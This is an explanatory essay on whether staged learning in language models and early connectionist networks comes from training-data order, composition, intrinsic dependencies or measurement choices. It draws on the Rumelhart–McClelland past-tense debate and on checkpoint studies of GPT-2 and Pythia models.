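# Do language models learn in stages because of the order of their training data?

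## The question, and an early case in which the schedule made the stage

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Developers create one mainly through pretraining, a long first phase in which the network learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. Partway through pretraining, a model may handle one point of grammar well and still fail on another that it will master later. Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) found in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* that models with different starting weights, sizes and training texts learned points of English grammar in a similar order. They studied this partly because children also acquire much of their language in a regular order.

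It is less clear why the sequence exists. A developer or a random-number generator fixes the order of a model's training text, so the model might learn one thing before another simply because the relevant text came first. But that text might also have been more common, or the later ability might depend on the earlier one. The improvement might even have been smooth, and the researcher's choice of test and measuring points made it look like a series of steps.

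### Pretraining and the training stream

To pretrain a language model, developers gather web pages, books, computer code and other text, convert it into tokens and cut it into sequences of equal length. At each training step, the model receives the next batch of these sequences and predicts every token from the ones before it. A score called the loss measures how little probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make those tokens slightly more probable. The training stream is the whole sequence of batches, in the order the model receives them.

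The weights at step 10,000 therefore depend on the starting weights and the first 10,000 batches, but not on any later batch. Researchers can examine these weights because developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. Choshen and colleagues write L_t for the checkpoint of a model L at time t and describe it by a list of 67 accuracies, one for each set of sentence pairs in BLiMP, a test of English grammar. Each pair contains a grammatical sentence and a near-copy with an error in it, and the model gets the pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. How these accuracies change over training is the model's learning trajectory. The step at which one of them first passes a chosen threshold, say 80%, is the acquisition time for that ability. A stage, or phase, is a stretch of training in which the model shows one characteristic pattern of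 behaviour.

Raw training text is usually grouped by source. A web crawl contains thousands of consecutive pages from one site, and an encyclopaedia is a single block. If developers trained a model on the text in this order, its weights would drift towards the current source, and it could lose part of what it had learned from earlier ones. So developers usually shuffle the sequences into a random order before training. A number called the seed determines the shuffle, and usually the starting weights as well. After a full shuffle the stream is stationary, which means that any two long stretches contain the same mix of text, apart from chance differences.

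In practice, some developers shuffle only within large files or within a memory buffer, so some of the clumping remains. Many also switch to a different, usually higher-quality data mixture late in pretraining, a period known as midtraining.

### Four possible sources of a stage

Data order and data composition are easy to confuse. Data order is which texts come early in training and which come late, with the set of texts held fixed. Data composition is how much of each kind of text, construction or fact the data contains, whatever the order.

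Let p_t denote the composition of the data that the model receives at step t. An order artifact is an apparent stage that exists because certain data came at a certain time, so it can occur only if p_t varies with t. If p_t is the same at every step, order cannot explain why the model behaves differently at step 5,000 and step 50,000. The variation may be deliberate, as in midtraining or in a curriculum (a planned, non-random order, such as the simple-before-complex sentences that Jeffrey Elman gave a small network in 1993). It may also be accidental, as when a shuffle happens to group some rare material together. Variation in p_t does not guarantee a stage, since the mixture can change without affecting any test score. A researcher can test whether a stage is an order artifact by training again on the same texts in a different order, which will make an order artifact move or disappear.

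A composition effect is an order of acquisition that results from how common each kind of data is. Suppose each batch holds B sequences and a fraction f of all sequences contain some construction. In a stationary stream, the expected number of exposures to that construction after t steps is fBt. If learning takes k exposures, the acquisition time is about k/(fB) steps, so the model learns common constructions before rare ones even if nobody arranged the data that way. Changing the proportions changes this order, but reshuffling the data does not.

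In an intrinsic ordering, the sequence follows from the abilities themselves. One ability may depend on another, as making a verb agree with a distant subject plausibly depends on telling subjects from other nouns. Or one may be more complex and need more examples. Either kind of sequence should survive a reshuffle of the data. A sequence due to dependency also holds at any proportions, but a large enough change in proportions can reverse one due to complexity. If one skill needs ten times as many examples as another, a model will still learn it first from a mixture with twenty times as many examples of it.

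The remaining source of stages is measurement. A threshold makes a gradual rise look like an event at a specific point in training, and widely spaced checkpoints can make two events look like one. Changing the test, the threshold or the checkpoint spacing changes this kind of stage, even if the training run is the same.

### An invented example with two skills

A made-up example shows how much these explanations differ. Suppose a model has two skills to learn, A and B, and masters each on its 50,000th exposure. Real learning is more gradual, but a sharp threshold keeps the arithmetic simple. Each step uses 1,024 sequences. Skill A occurs in 1% of all sequences and skill B in 0.1%, and no sequence contains both. Each step therefore includes, on average, 10.24 exposures to A and about 1.02 to B, so the model learns A near step 4,880 and B near step 48,800. The table shows how changing the data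 affects those times in a run of 60,000 steps.

| Training stream | Model learns A near step | Model learns B near step |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, A in 1% of sequences and B in 0.1% | 4,880 | 48,800 |
| Same texts, new shuffle | 4,880, give or take about 20 | 48,800, give or take about 220 |
| Shuffled, A in 0.1% and B in 1% | 48,800 | 4,880 |
| Original texts, all sequences with B placed first | 4,940 | 49 |

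The figures for the new shuffle are small because large random counts vary little in relative terms. If independent random events have an expected count of n, the actual count has a standard deviation of about √n, which is 1/√n as a fraction of n. For 50,000 exposures, that is 1/√50,000, or 0.45%. Shuffling a finite corpus gives even less variation, because every sequence has to appear somewhere. Reshuffling therefore changes both acquisition times by well under 1%, whereas changing the proportions changes them tenfold and sorting reverses their order.

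A composition effect and an intrinsic ordering both predict that common abilities will appear in the same sequence after the training data is reshuffled. A reshuffling experiment can therefore provide evidence against an effect of data order, but it cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

Chance matters much more for rare items. If a fact is in only four sequences of the same 60,000-step run, it first appears around step 12,000 on average, but the standard deviation is almost 10,000 steps. Its first appearance can easily fall in different halves of training with two different seeds. A full shuffle therefore rules out order as an explanation for broad skills with tens of thousands of examples, but order remains a possible explanation for single facts.

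Now suppose B cannot begin to form until the model has learned A, so that earlier examples of B are wasted. With the original proportions, the model learns A near step 4,880 and B near step 53,700. With the proportions exchanged, it learns A near step 48,800 and B again near step 53,700, so B comes second either way. No ordering of the data can make the model learn B before A, but putting all the sequences with B first prevents it from learning B at all, because it goes through them before it can use them.

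Widely spaced checkpoints can entirely hide the difference in when the model learns A and B. A researcher who saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps sees the model learn A early and B more than 40 checkpoints later. If the checkpoints are 50,000 steps apart, both skills are absent at the start and present at the next checkpoint, so the researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model learned them at the same time.

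### The past-tense network

Psychologists argued over a real case of this kind in the 1980s and 1990s, when networks far smaller than today's were trained on the English past tense. Most English verbs take -ed (*walk*, *walked*), but a minority do something else (*go*, *went*). *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) described the usual account of how children learn these forms. Children begin with a few very frequent verbs, mostly irregular, and tend to get them right. Then they learn more verbs, mostly regular, and begin to over-regularise, saying *comed* or *camed* although they used to say *came*. At this point they can also produce a past tense for an invented verb, such as *ricked* for *rick*. Later the correct irregular forms return alongside the regular pattern. Psychologists call this drop and recovery in performance on irregular verbs a U-shaped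 curve.

Many researchers took the middle stage as evidence that the child had acquired a rule. Rumelhart and McClelland wanted to show that a network with no explicit rule could go through the same three stages. Their network had 460 input units for the sounds of the verb stem and 460 output units for the sounds of the past tense, with an adjustable connection from every input unit to every output unit. Each unit stood for a combination of three sound features, one from a given sound and one from each of its neighbours. All connections started at zero. On each learning trial, the network received a stem and produced an output, which the learning procedure compared unit by unit with the correct past tense. The procedure then slightly strengthened the connections from active inputs to any output unit that was wrongly off, and slightly weakened those to any that was wrongly on.

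Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network for 10 passes on the 10 most frequent verbs in their list, 8 of them irregular. They then added 410 verbs of medium frequency, 334 regular and 76 irregular, and trained it on all 420 for another 190 passes. Regular verbs rose from 20% of the training set to 80% between the 10th pass and the 11th.

For the first ten trials the network did equally well on regular and irregular verbs. From trial 11, when the new verbs came in, its performance fell on the early irregular verbs but not on the regular ones. From about trial 11 to trial 30 the over-regularised forms of those irregular verbs were stronger in the output than the correct forms. After that the correct forms were stronger again, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

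All the verbs share one set of connections. Each regular verb strengthens the links from the sounds of its stem to the sounds of -ed, and with 336 regular verbs in each pass, nearly every sound a stem can contain is soon linked to -ed. *Come* shares sounds with many of these verbs, so the model starts adding -ed to it too. As training repeatedly pairs *come* with *came*, the model slowly builds connections particular to that verb, including negative ones that suppress the regular ending.

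Rumelhart and McClelland attributed the speed of the change to the sudden influx of medium-frequency verbs, and conceded that their training schedule exaggerated both the contrast between early and late experience and the abruptness of the transition. They justified the schedule by arguing that children hear verbs of all kinds throughout, but can learn the past tense only of verbs they already know fairly well in the present. A child's vocabulary grows explosively at some point, so the set of verbs available for past-tense learning would too.

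### The objection from the input

In 1988 Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism*, attacked the model on many grounds, mostly about whether such a network can represent language at all. Their objection to the U-shaped curve was about data. Performance begins to fall exactly at the boundary between the two training sets, and they thought the change in the input directly caused the fall, not any spontaneous maturation or reorganisation inside the network. If irregular verbs had suddenly begun to outnumber regular ones, they argued, the network could just as well have over-regularised first and become accurate later. Given suitable shifts in the mixture, "just about any shape of curve at all is possible".

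In the terms above, they were calling the stage an order artifact, and the numbers support this. The opening phase consists of 100 presentations (10 verbs, 10 times each) out of 79,900 in the run, or about 0.13%. Scattering those 100 presentations at random among the rest would have kept the total composition the same but removed the early period of mostly irregular input. It would very likely also have removed the early period of correct irregular verbs. However, Rumelhart and McClelland took their results from a single long run, so there is no shuffled control to confirm this.

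An order artifact in a network could still be a good model of children if their experience had the same kind of break. To check this, Pinker and Prince counted the verbs in speech samples from three children, known as Adam, Eve and Sarah, at five stages of development, and added a fourth child at the one-word stage. The share of regular verbs in the children's vocabularies stayed close to 50% throughout. It did not rise before over-regularisation began, and rapid growth in vocabulary did not always come first either. Because the count covers verbs the children themselves used, it is evidence against both a change in what they heard and the filter that Rumelhart and McClelland had proposed.

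The training also repeated verbs in the wrong proportions. The three children's parents used irregular verbs much more often than regular ones, with token ratios of 2.5 to 1, 5 to 1 and 3.5 to 1. The network was trained on *go* and *went* only 10 times before the regular verbs were added, and then on each regular verb 190 times. Pinker and Prince wondered whether 190 rounds on the first ten verbs would have fixed the irregular forms so firmly that the network would never have over-regularised them.

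Their clearest evidence comes from plurals. Only 4 of the 25 most frequent concrete count nouns in English have irregular plurals, so no child goes through a period in which irregular plurals dominate. The U-shaped sequence still appears. Adam said *feet* nine times in the recordings, starting at two years and four months, before he first said *foots* at three years and nine months. A switch from mostly irregular to mostly regular input therefore does not produce the sequence in plurals.

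Pinker and Prince preferred explanations that lay inside the child. A separate rule mechanism might start working as the child matures, or once the child knows enough regular examples. Or, as they thought more likely, the child might first have to work out that *come* and *came* are forms of one verb, since until then it has no pairs from which to learn a pattern. In this second account the order is intrinsic, because generalisation depends on pairing.

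### Networks without the switch

On the other side of the debate, Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman ran simulations to test whether a network could over-regularise when its training data stayed the same. *Connectionists Approaches to Language Processing and Acquisition* (Plunkett, 1991) reports experiments with a constant set of 500 invented verbs. The network had an intermediate layer of 20 units, which Rumelhart and McClelland's lacked. It had to learn four kinds of past tense: a regular suffix, no change (as in *hit*), a vowel change (as in *ring*, *rang*) and wholly arbitrary forms (as in *go*, *went*). Plunkett varied the number of verbs in each class and how often each verb came up across simulations, but he introduced no discontinuity into any training set. (His account of the 1986 model gives its starting set as 18 verbs, 16 of them irregular, but the original chapter gives 10 verbs,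 8 of them irregular.)

In many of the simulations, the network still applied the regular pattern to arbitrary verbs for a time and later recovered. In some, it began making errors on verbs of the *hit* type that it had previously got right, which is a small-scale version of the U-shaped pattern. Plunkett attributed the errors to one set of connections having to satisfy several competing demands, so that the network first reorganises itself around the dominant pattern and later accommodates the exceptions.

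So over-regularisation does not need a switch in the input. This does not show that the 1986 curve had some other cause, because the networks and the verbs were different and the coincidence at trial 11 remains. The errors also still depended on the data, since they came and went with the size of each verb class and the frequency of its members. Because p_t did not change, Plunkett's results cannot be an order artifact, but they look like a composition effect. In the simulations where the sound of a verb gave no clue to its class, the networks, unlike children, never mastered all four classes together.

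In 1993 Plunkett and Marchman published another model, in which the verb set started small and grew gradually. This was closer to a child's experience than a fixed list or a sudden large addition of verbs. As the set grew, the network moved from learning verbs by rote to treating them systematically. Plunkett (1996), in *Development in a Connectionist Framework*, compared the network's error curve with that of one of 83 children whose speech other researchers had analysed. Both began with an error-free period, followed by a low rate of over-regularisation.

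Marcus (1995), in *The acquisition of the English past tense in children and multilayered connectionist networks*, argued that the likeness was exaggerated, partly by unexplained changes in how the graphs were plotted. He also repeated the 1988 complaint, writing that the simulation's U-shaped development occurred only after an abrupt change in the training regimen. Partway through, the number of training passes for each new verb suddenly dropped. On his reading, the curve still depended on a break in the schedule, but the break was now in the rate at which new verbs arrived rather than in the kind of verb.

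Marcus also found that the network's errors differed from children's. Children over-regularise vowel-change verbs more than no-change verbs, and they over-regularise more often than they wrongly apply irregular patterns. The network did the opposite in both cases, and the cruder 1986 model had done better on both. Marcus left open whether any network of this type could match a child without unrealistic external changes.

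In a later chapter, in *Relations between Variables*, Marcus reviews 21 network models of inflection and draws attention to a result from Plunkett and Marchman's experiments. They varied the proportion of regular verbs, and the network's tendency to extend the regular ending to new verbs followed the number of regular verbs in its vocabulary. When less than half of the verbs were regular, the network barely generalised. This is an effect of the data's composition, and the threshold is awkward for the model. The children in Pinker and Prince's count over-regularised with vocabularies that were about half regular, at the edge of the range where the network generalises. German is harder still for such a model, because Marcus reports that speakers treat the plural ending -s as the default for unusual words, although it applies to fewer than 10% of German nouns.

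It is also unclear how distinct the stage is in children. For about twenty trials, the 1986 network favoured the over-regularised form of its early irregular verbs over the correct one. Children over-regularise far less often; the preschoolers in the data that Marcus cites made errors such as *eated* at a rate of about 4%. Rumelhart and McClelland had warned that the three-stage description was somewhat misleading, since a child may use the correct form and two different wrong ones within one conversation. McClelland and Patterson later argued that children acquire the regular past tense gradually rather than suddenly. If so, the three-stage sequence is partly a result of how researchers divided a slow, uneven process.

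The two camps never settled the larger dispute about rules, and after 25 years Seidenberg and Plaut judged it unclear who had won. There is less doubt about the effect of the schedule. When Rumelhart and McClelland changed the training mixture at trial 11, the network's behaviour changed at the same point, and the mechanism that connects the two is well understood. A schedule can create a stage that looks enough like a child's to persuade people that it has the same cause.

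### From 420 verbs to a shuffled corpus

A fully shuffled corpus has no planned switch in its mix of verbs like the one at trial 11. Suppose a batch contains 10,000 past-tense verbs, half of them regular. If the verbs fell into batches independently, the regular share would vary between batches with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. Real texts repeat their verbs, so the true variation would be somewhat larger, but still far smaller than a jump from 20% to 80%. If a model trained on such a stream gets *came* right, then produces *comed*, then recovers, a planned switch in the mixture can't be the explanation.

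Even so, intrinsic ordering is not the only possible explanation. Training on Plunkett's constant verb set produced temporary errors that depended on the proportions in the data. Plunkett also describes a network that learned to name images while its structure and training data stayed constant. It named few objects correctly for a long time and then improved very suddenly, much as many toddlers do late in their second year. An abrupt change in behaviour is therefore poor evidence of an abrupt change in the data, and there are several theoretical explanations of how constant data can produce abrupt changes in behaviour.

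Rumelhart and McClelland defended their schedule with an idea that may apply to language models better than the schedule itself does. They supposed that children hear every kind of verb from the start, but that what a child already knows determines which kinds it can learn from. Similarly, the mix of training data may stay the same throughout while the part that a language model can learn from grows. The result would look like a curriculum, although nobody had arranged the data. Pinker and Prince's counts went against this idea for children learning the past tense, but it remains possible for language models. Reshuffling the data could not reveal it, because the order in which the usable part grows would come from the model and would be the same in every shuffle.

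## Learning trajectories observed in language models, and how a stage is measured

Researchers comparing children with a modern language model can test the model as often as they like during training without disturbing it, an advantage that Rumelhart and McClelland's critics lacked. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, used this to test whether GPT-2, a language model design that OpenAI published in 2019, learns grammar in the same stages as children. They trained 48 models from scratch, each with ten passes through WikiText-103, a 181 MB collection of Wikipedia articles. Each model had its own seed, so the runs differed in data order as well as in starting weights.

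Evanson and colleagues tested each model on 96 probes every 100 training steps. Each probe is a set of sentence pairs like those in BLiMP, which supplied most of the probes. By the end of training, all 48 models scored above chance on 64 probes. For each of these, the researchers defined the acquisition time as the step at which a model reached 90% of its final accuracy. They then ranked the probes by acquisition time within each model and compared the rankings. The average correlation between two models was 0.743, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. When they shuffled one ranking in each pair and repeated this 1,000 times, the average never reached 0.743.

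So most of the learning order does not come from one chance arrangement of the text. However, all 48 models were trained on the same articles, so the order could still be a composition effect or an intrinsic one, as Evanson and colleagues acknowledge. Simple sentences are more frequent than nested ones and also take fewer operations to build, and the experiment does not separate frequency from complexity.

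### Three stages in 54 children

The data on children came from Friedmann and colleagues (2021), who recorded 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 to 71 months at home and sorted 11 constructions into three stages. Evanson and colleagues had a usable matching probe for only one construction per stage. The three probes test subject-verb agreement in simple sentences (stage 1), in *wh-* questions (stage 2) and across relative clauses (stage 3). Of the 48 models, 46 learned them in the same order as the children.

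Evanson and colleagues put the probability of this happening by chance at about 10⁻³⁶, which treats each model as an independent draw from the six possible orders. This overstates the evidence that the models resemble children, because the models share a design, a corpus and, as the correlation of 0.743 shows, much of their learning order. If one model has the children's order, most of the others will too. The chance that their common order would match the children's if it were arbitrary is one in six, since there are only three items.

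The third stage is also doubtful. In *the cat of the lady is hungry*, both nouns are singular, so a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun gets the right answer. In *the cats of the lady are hungry*, this shortcut fails. The models never rose above chance on relative clauses where the shortcut fails, and their overall score for relative clauses was above chance only because the shortcut works on the other items. Even on questions, their accuracy on items where the shortcut fails barely reached chance, although Evanson and colleagues credit them with the syntax of that stage. A larger GPT-2, trained by OpenAI on 40 GB of text, scored above 75% on the same kinds of item, so the small models' learning order is weak evidence of when a model learns relative clauses.

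### Parallel and sequential learning

A model could acquire skills in a fixed order through either sequential or parallel learning. In sequential learning, a complex skill starts to improve only after the model has mastered simpler ones. This should happen if the complex skill strictly depends on the simpler ones. In parallel learning, all the skills improve from the beginning, but at different rates. This should happen if the model is simply collecting examples of everything at once, because rarer or harder skills would take longer to learn.

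Evanson and colleagues found that learning happened in parallel. They divided the 64 probes into early, middle and late groups, and in all three groups 95% of the probes were already improving within the first 300 steps. If scores on the late probes had still been flat apart from noise, only about half of those probes would have shown a rise.

However, a score can rise early in training before a model has learned the skill being tested. In the agreement tests, the models at first favoured plural verbs whatever the subject. Accuracy on items with a plural verb rose sharply and then dropped, while accuracy on items with a singular verb did the reverse.

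Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, came to the opposite conclusion with a different measure. They took about 450 checkpoints of a GPT-2 model that other researchers had trained on web text, and compared its predictions after different kinds of verb. After *gave … to the*, a competent speaker expects a recipient such as *public* or *family*, and after *went … to the*, a place such as *airport*. They measured how far apart the model's predictions were with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. While it stays at zero, the model cannot have learned any difference between the two kinds of verb.

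By this measure, the abilities began at clearly separate times. Before step 100, the model started to distinguish verbs that take an object from verbs that don't. It started to distinguish classes such as *give* and *go* after step 100, and relative clauses after step 1,000. Two more runs with different seeds gave the same sequence, and the divergence stayed close to zero before each onset.

The two results conflict less than the labels suggest. Relative clauses with verbs like *give* began to register at a median of step 1,900, but the difference between verbs like *give* and verbs like *go* kept growing until about step 3,000. The model began learning the abilities at different times, but it started each new one before it had mastered the last. Divergence can also mislead, because a non-zero value means only that the model responds to some difference between the sentences, which may not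 be the grammatical one. In the relative-clause test, the model separated the two kinds of sentence almost from the start of training because every comparison sentence contained the word *thinks*. When Jian and Manning varied that verb, the effect shrank.

Jian and Manning argue that the sequence cannot come from shifts in the training data, because its mix stays the same throughout ordinary pretraining. The argument is sound for constructions this common if the text was well shuffled. They also concede that differences in the constructions' frequency could produce the same order.

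### Words, where the orders come apart

Language models resemble children much less in how they learn individual words. *Large Language Models and Children Have Different Learning Trajectories in Determiner Acquisition* (La Fiandra, Fernandez Echeverri et al., 2025) compares the use of *the* and *a* in the recorded speech of four children and in the output of Pythia-70M. This model has 70 million weights and belongs to the Pythia family, which the research group EleutherAI released with 154 checkpoints per model. At each of 15 checkpoints, the researchers gave the model 100 lines of a parent's speech to continue. The children, from the age of about 18 months, used *a* more than *the* at first and left out many articles. At step 128, the earliest checkpoint at which the model reliably produced language, every article it produced was *the*. By the end of training, the model used the two words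 about equally, as the children eventually did.

Frequency is the obvious explanation for why the model started with *the*, which is about twice as common in English as *a* and *an*. This would be a composition effect, because practically every batch contains both words however the data is shuffled. But frequency does not explain why the model ended up using the two words equally. La Fiandra and colleagues suggest that children start with *a* because *the* requires an idea of uniqueness, since *the ball* means a particular ball that the listener can identify.

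The model's first "stage" is also partly a result of how the researchers generated text. At step 128 its output consisted of loops such as *and the, and the the the*, with no article used properly. The researchers always took the most probable next token. If a model gave *the* a probability of 6% and *a* 3% in every position, this procedure would never produce *a*, and the model would appear not to have learned the word at all. The method also affects results for children, since some experiments that prompt children to speak have found that they overuse *the*, whereas in these recordings of everyday speech they began with *a*.

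Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt published a broader comparison of vocabulary the same year, *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*. They trained GPT-2 models on three corpora, one of them made up entirely of speech to children. For 305 words, they compared when the models acquired each word with the age at which half of American children say it, according to their carers. They used nine tests of whether a model knows a word, because there is no agreed one. Some measure the probability the model gives the word where it belongs, some measure the probability it gives the word where it doesn't belong, and others measure how close its predictions are to those of a much larger model. The correlations between the models' order of acquisition and the children's were all between -0.31 and 0.31.

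Different factors predict when models and children learn a word. On the largest corpus, word frequency alone accounted for 61% of the variation in when models learned words, when learning was measured in the most common way, by how low a probability the model assigns to a word in its proper contexts. In children, frequency alone accounted for less than 1%, and the best single predictor was concreteness, at 26%. Children learn concrete words such as *ball* earlier than abstract ones, but the models tended to learn them later.

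Even where children and language models learn in the same order, they may not learn in the same way. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) fitted a model of vocabulary growth to records of 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In this model, a learner's ability grows in proportion to κ log t, where t is age for a child and the amount of training data for a language model. If κ is 1, each exposure to a word counts the same whenever it comes, and if κ is larger, later exposures count for more. The estimates of κ ran from 10.6 to 13.3 for children, but clustered around 1 for GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children.

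Estimating acquisition time as k/(fB) steps assumes that every exposure counts equally, so the estimate suits these models much better than children. Frank's result is also some evidence against the idea that a model can learn from more of its data as its knowledge grows, at least for single words at this small scale.

### How the choice of threshold makes a stage

Evanson and colleagues noticed that agreement in simple sentences was among the last probes in their ranking that their models learned, even though it should be about the easiest. A test of long-distance *wh-* questions was among the first. Yet in the comparison with children, agreement in simple sentences came first. The results differ because the ranking counted a probe as learned when the model reached 90% of its final accuracy, while the comparison with children used a fixed threshold of 55%.

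An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a model starts at 50%, which is guessing, on two skills, X and Y. Both improve from the first step and slow down at the same rate, with accuracy after t steps given by

accuracy = 50 + g(1 − e^(−t/4000)).

The total gain, g, is 45 points for X and 10 points for Y, so X ends at 95% and Y at 60%. The model learns the two skills fully in parallel, since at every moment it has made the same fraction of its total gain on each. The table gives each skill's acquisition time by three reasonable criteria.

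| Criterion | X acquired at step | Y acquired at step | Apparent order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reaches 55% | 471 | 2,773 | X, then Y |
| Accuracy reaches 90% of its final value | 6,221 | 2,043 | Y, then X |
| Half of the total gain is complete | 2,773 | 2,773 | Together |

The fixed threshold gives a stage 1 of about 2,300 steps, in which the model has only X, and then a stage 2, in which it has both. The relative threshold gives the stages in the opposite order, and neither stage corresponds to any event in the model.

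A relative threshold is especially unreliable for skills that the model never learns well. If a model's final score on a two-choice test is 55%, 90% of that is 49.5%, so a model that is guessing already counts as having acquired the skill. Evanson and colleagues suspect that noise made some of their weakest probes cross the threshold early. A fixed threshold has a different bias, because it makes skills seem to be learned earlier if they have a higher maximum score or a more helpful shortcut.

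The problem remains with more elaborate methods. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a model on 100 million words and tracked its preference for the grammatical sentence on the 67 BLiMP sets. They used two statistical procedures to locate the moment of change. One compares the average preference before and after each checkpoint and picks the checkpoint where the two averages differ most. The other cuts the curve into stretches, each as uniform as possible, and takes the first cut. For the nine sets they classed as late but correct, the average moment of change was step 20,367 by the first procedure and step 6,994 by the second.

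The two methods can disagree about the order in which a model learns closely related skills. A pronoun like *herself* has to match its antecedent in gender and in number. Comparing averages puts gender at step 2,300 and number at step 20,000, but cutting the curve into uniform stretches puts gender at step 9,750 and number at step 4,900. The averages also give each checkpoint equal weight, and Manna and colleagues saved checkpoints more often early in training, so a different saving schedule could also have changed the result.

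The choice of test matters at least as much as the choice of threshold. Ficarra and colleagues tried nine measures on the same models and words, and most pairs of measures were weakly or even negatively correlated. They also had to abandon thresholds, because several of the measures rise and fall over training, and instead used the point where a curve settles down. Under a strict definition of settling, the curves for up to half of the words in the smallest corpus never settled.

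Results on tests of meaning and grammar also depend on the method of measurement. Several earlier studies found that models learn syntax before meaning, but *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) describes models whose knowledge of verb meanings climbed steadily while their syntax stayed near chance. According to the paper, this order depends on how one measures syntax. AlKhamissi (2025) reports that Pythia models' internal activity comes to resemble human brain activity before their scores on grammar tests improve. One explanation he offers is that those tests count answers as right or wrong, and so miss gradual progress.

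### Averages, axes and checkpoints

Averaging over many tests tends to hide stages. If a hundred skills each appear suddenly but at different times, their average rises smoothly. If one skill improves while another declines by the same amount, the average does not change.

*Fifty shapes of BLiMP* (Bunzeck and Zarrieß, 2024) tracked accuracy on each of the 67 BLiMP sets in four small models of its own and six Pythia models, and sorted the curves by shape. In the largest Pythia model, with 1.4 billion weights, the averaged curves rise during the first 4–5% of training and then stay fairly level. The individual curves are much less orderly. Of the 268 curves from the small models, 27% were ill-behaved, meaning that accuracy ended lower than it had been or never settled. Of the 402 Pythia curves, 22% were ill-behaved. Some pairs of related tests were almost mirror images, with one improving as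 the other got worse. The shapes were assigned partly by eye, so the percentages are approximate, but learning can clearly follow a regular order on average while being irregular on many individual tests.

A smooth, stable curve can be misleading too. On one test of pronouns, nearly all the models scored almost perfectly throughout. In every pair of sentences, the grammatical one contains a word like *her* and the ungrammatical one contains a word like *herself*. *Her* is about 27 times as common as *herself* in a large web corpus, so a model can pass by preferring common words.

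Plots can also make smooth learning look like stages. Researchers usually plot training time on a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width, because so much happens early. For example, a skill that follows 1 − e^(−t/1000), where t is the training step, improves fastest at the first step and more slowly after that, so it has no initial waiting period. It is 1% complete at step 10, 10% at step 100, 63% at step 1,000 and 99% at step 5,000, which on a logarithmic axis looks like a long flat start, a steep climb and a plateau. The slope on that axis is t times the true slope, here (t/1000)e^(−t/1000), which is close to zero at first and peaks at step 1,000.

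The choice of axis matters for claims about phases. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) describes three phases in how Pythia learns word forms: a steady start that ends before the model has read 100 million tokens, accelerated learning until somewhere between 1 and 10 billion, and then a plateau. Pythia reads about 2 million tokens per step, so the steady start lasts at most about 50 of its 143,000 steps. On a logarithmic axis that begins at step 1, those 50 steps take up a third of the width. The flat start may be real, but confirming it would require plotting the first few hundred steps on a linear axis.

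Ordinary axes and evenly spaced checkpoints can instead hide early learning. According to *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), the Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights learns the usual order of English adjectives (*big red*, not *red big*) within about the first 1.5% of its training, or by around step 2,100. Someone with 20 evenly spaced checkpoints, one every 7,150 steps, would find the skill already in place at the first. EleutherAI saved extra Pythia checkpoints between steps 1 and 512, which is why so much of this research uses Pythia. The developers of OLMo 3, another open model, released no checkpoints from around the time the model starts learning word forms, so *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* could not observe that phase.

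### One run, and many models with one data order

Even if a stage appears under every reasonable measure, its cause remains uncertain when it comes from a single training run. *From Next-Token to Mathematics* (2024) tested checkpoints of the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion weights, on problems sorted by American school grade. At step 28,000, the model did best on a kindergarten skill, adding and subtracting within 5. By step 57,000, its best skills also included two kinds of first-grade word problem. Around the middle of training, it started to become proficient at a sixth-grade skill, evaluating powers such as squares and cubes.

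This looks like a school curriculum, and each of the rival explanations predicts it. Small sums are presumably more common in text than powers. Word problems require addition, and powers require multiplication. A batch of school exercises may also have happened to come early in the training stream. The analysis covers only the seven skills on which the final model reached at least 30%, so a different cut-off would have given a different set. The run used one data order and one set of proportions, so its checkpoints can't show what would have happened with others.

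Testing more models helps only if they differ in a way relevant to the question. Shah, Bhardwaj and Varma (2024), in *Development of Cognitive Intelligence in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested ten families of models on four abilities psychologists measure in people: comparing numbers, judging grammar, knowing which members of a category are typical (a sparrow is a more typical bird than a penguin), and completing abstract patterns. They found that, regardless of model size, there was a window during training when the models' progress best matched human cognitive development. After that window, training continued to reduce the loss but did not improve the match.

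However, only two of the ten families, Amber and Pythia, included checkpoints from during training, and Amber came in one size, so the finding about size rests on Pythia. EleutherAI trained all the original Pythia models on the same text in the same order so that researchers could compare sizes without other differences interfering. This is a drawback for studying data order, because if a cluster of arithmetic exercises happened to fall just before step 28,000, every Pythia model would train on it at that point, and several might improve at arithmetic together. One would expect the sizes to agree whether the cause was an intrinsic ordering, a composition effect or an order artifact, so their agreement hardly helps to decide between these explanations.

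That does not make an order artifact likely, since chance clusters in a well-shuffled stream matter mainly for rare material. The timing of a stage could also help identify its cause, because an order artifact is tied to a place in the training stream and should appear at about the same step in models of every size. If larger models reach a stage much earlier, the position of the data is a poor explanation for it.

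Shah and Varma themselves later warned, in *The potential* (2025), that the developmental trajectories seen in models "might be artifacts of the pre-training order", and they called for studies of what the training data contains and in what sequence. The 48 runs of Evanson and colleagues already count against this for common points of grammar, because each run had its own data order. The original Pythia models cannot settle the question at any size, but researchers have since trained more Pythia models with new seeds.

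## Theory: how stages can arise when the data mix never changes

Some simple networks provably learn in steps when the data distribution never changes, and for the simplest of them a short formula gives the time of each step.

### The time to learn one pattern

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived this formula for deep linear networks in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. In a linear network, each unit only adds up its weighted inputs. A deep network has at least two layers of weights, with hidden units in between. Multiplying all the layers' weights together would give a one-layer network that computes the same function, so the extra layers don't let the network compute anything new, but they change the course of learning.

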